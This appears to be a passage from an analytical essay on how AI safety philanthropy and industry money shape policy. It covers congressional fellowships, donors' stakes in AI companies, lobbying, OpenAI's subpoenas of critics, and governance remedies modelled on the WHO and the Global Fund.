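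The Washington Examiner's later investigation, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, reports that Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. One fellow supported controls on chip exports while working for a House committee. Senator Jim Banks hosted another, then introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office did not say whether the fellow had helped. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder. Some fellows, though, had published essays against heavy regulation and apocalyptic claims about AI.

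Fellows can affect legislation, and Open Philanthropy itself listed drafting it among the tasks of congressional fellows. But an office that asks for an AI expert probably wants to work on AI already, so it might have produced the same bill without a fellow. Testing this would require comparing similar offices that did and did not get one. Without that comparison, the reporting supports the claim that money determined who had access to the senators, but not that it changed their conclusions.

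Politico published two more investigations that December. One reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff in October that its analyses had informed a forthcoming White House action. The other found that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a separate group of six AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Companies with a direct financial interest in the laws were therefore also gaining access to Congress through fellowships.

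### Donors who own part of the industry

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have helped finance AI companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Open Philanthropy also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling them. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from November 2026, when Anthropic went public and the shares were worth billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell who now controls the shares or whether the proceeds will fund work on AI.

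Tallinn has said his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that criticism of this is fair, but disputes that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. His approach leaves the conflict of interest in place, so the public has to judge him by his grants.

Bill Gates owned about 1.3 per cent of Microsoft shortly before he left its board in 2020, and Microsoft is now one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. The trust that manages the Gates Foundation's endowment sold about two-thirds of its Microsoft shares in the third quarter of 2025, but this did not affect Gates's personal shares. The taxes on AI that he proposes would probably cost Microsoft money. A ban on releasing powerful models with removable safeguards could help Microsoft by holding back competitors that give their models away.

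The donors' statements and grants do not suggest that their shares in Anthropic have kept them from opposing what it does. Moskovitz said in November that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", and Tallinn helps to pay for PauseAI's campaign against frontier training. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it, which is where agreement should have appeared if Anthropic's wealth had bought it.

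Selection is harder to rule out. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, complained in 2023 that funders avoided public campaigns for one because they did not want to lose their influence inside AI companies. The recent grant to PauseAI shows that this reluctance was not permanent, but there would be little evidence of any group that closed for lack of money in the meantime. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", according to TNW. But Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Coefficient hopes to advise more of them on their giving.

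Opponents of regulation also use these connections to attack its supporters. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI. The same month, the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit concern about AI before it leads to legislation. It is useful to know who funds a warning, but the funding does not show whether the warning is true.

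### Does money for catastrophic risk crowd out present harms?

The charge that catastrophe has crowded out discrimination and surveillance could refer to money, public attention or lawmakers' time.

There is only weak evidence that Moskovitz and Tuna's AI funding has taken money away from work on present harms. They would probably not have given that money to civil rights groups otherwise, since their other main causes include global health and farm animals. The older foundations were also still willing to fund work on present harms, as their $500 million pledge to Humanity AI shows. Groups may still compete for the same staff.

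In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Among more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Respondents gave most weight to the immediate harms throughout. Because the experiments recorded opinions soon after people read a short text, they do not measure the effects of years of campaigning.

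Crowding out is most likely with lawmakers' time, because a committee can hold only so many hearings. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which critics cited as a victory for the network focused on catastrophic risk, had sections on civil rights and workers as well as reporting requirements for the largest models. One order is not enough to show whether crowding out happened. Comparing how committees divided their hearings and bills before and after the fellows arrived would give stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

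### What the industry spends

The companies can outspend most of their critics. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, about 4% of that. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI and Horizon does not lobby.

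Election spending is larger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta set up its own funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

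Anthropic's gift makes it hard to treat the contest as one between industry and safety advocates. The company may be promoting views its founders have long held, backing rules that would cost its rivals more to follow, or both. NGOs that take a company's money also find it harder to argue that they are a check on the industry.

Companies can also use the courts to put pressure on their critics. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its conversion into a profit-making company. It sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI laws. The subpoena also covered Encode's messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode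 denied that Musk was funding the group.

Asking who pays for a campaign is reasonable, and Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit. Requesting messages about the bill is much harder to justify as a search for evidence in a dispute over OpenAI's structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Even a group that wins such a dispute has to pay lawyers, which a company can afford far more easily than an NGO with a handful of staff.

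### Remedies and their record

Publishing grants is the easiest remedy. Open Philanthropy's public database helped outsiders trace its money, including the grants its critics now cite. But disclosure is uneven. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has passed millions of dollars to Horizon from donors whose names are not listed with the grants. Even full disclosure only provides information, and accountability also requires someone with the power to impose penalties.

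Unearmarked money lets the recipient decide how to spend it. At the WHO, the most flexible voluntary contributions grew only from $235 million in 2010–11 to $285 million in 2020–21, and fell to $148 million in between, according to Iwunna and colleagues. Money tied only to a broad theme grew much faster, from $14 million to $480 million. Appeals to donors for flexible funding therefore had some effect, but mostly where donors kept some control over how the money was used.

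Higher dues would do more. *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization* reports that by 2018 member states had agreed to discuss financing but not to end the freeze on dues. In 2022 they accepted a plan for dues to cover half of the core budget by about 2030, and they approved 20 per cent increases in 2023 and 2025. But dues are more predictable than gifts only while members stay, and the WHO lost its largest contributor when the United States withdrew in January 2026.

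Another route is a separate fund-raising body. According to *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*, the foundation, created in 2020, seeks money from companies and rich individuals whom the WHO cannot approach directly. It promised to pass that money on as flexibly as possible. This could free the WHO from earmarks but make it depend on companies that its health advice affects. A pooled fund for AI governance would have the same problem if AI developers contributed.

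Having several funders protects an NGO if one leaves or fails. Some groups that may receive money from Anthropic's staff still worry about a repeat of FTX, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2022 led to demands for the return of grants. An NGO could refuse to take more than a third of its income from any one source. That would do little for its independence if its donors all took advice from Coefficient, and the NGO would have to write more reports for each new donor.

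Recusal keeps people with a conflict of interest out of a decision. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. When he moved to other work, he wrote that the funder would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its decisions. Recusal helps much less when the donor has the conflict. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has no staff of its own and works with Coefficient, which the couple co-founded. Coefficient's staff can decide a grant without the couple, but will know what they think. Selling the shares, or letting independent assessors make binding decisions, would be a stronger safeguard.

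A sunset clause limits how long a donor's influence lasts. The Atlantic Philanthropies kept its promise to close, shutting down in 2020 after giving away about $8 billion. The Gates Foundation plans to close in 2045, but that is a long time in AI, and a closing date does not make a donor more answerable in the meantime. A charter that governments must keep renewing would be more useful for a donor-funded AI institution.

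Joint oversight, such as the UN's committee with Ted Turner's foundation, gives officials from an outside body a say while the money is being spent, but they may be reluctant to offend a donor they need. A stronger arrangement would also give votes to the people affected.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has shared votes on its board between donors and those who receive or use the money since the 2000s. Each group holds half of the 20 voting seats. The recipients' half includes two seats for NGOs and one for people living with or affected by the diseases. Private foundations share a single seat. Important decisions need a two-thirds majority in each half, so the donors cannot outvote the recipients.

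An AI institution could copy this by giving seats to data workers' unions, patients' groups and governments without frontier developers, with each group choosing its own representative. The representatives could vote to block a bad decision, but they could not make donors fund the institution. In 2011 the Global Fund cancelled a round of new grants because donors had not provided enough money, and the patients' representative could do nothing about the shortfall.
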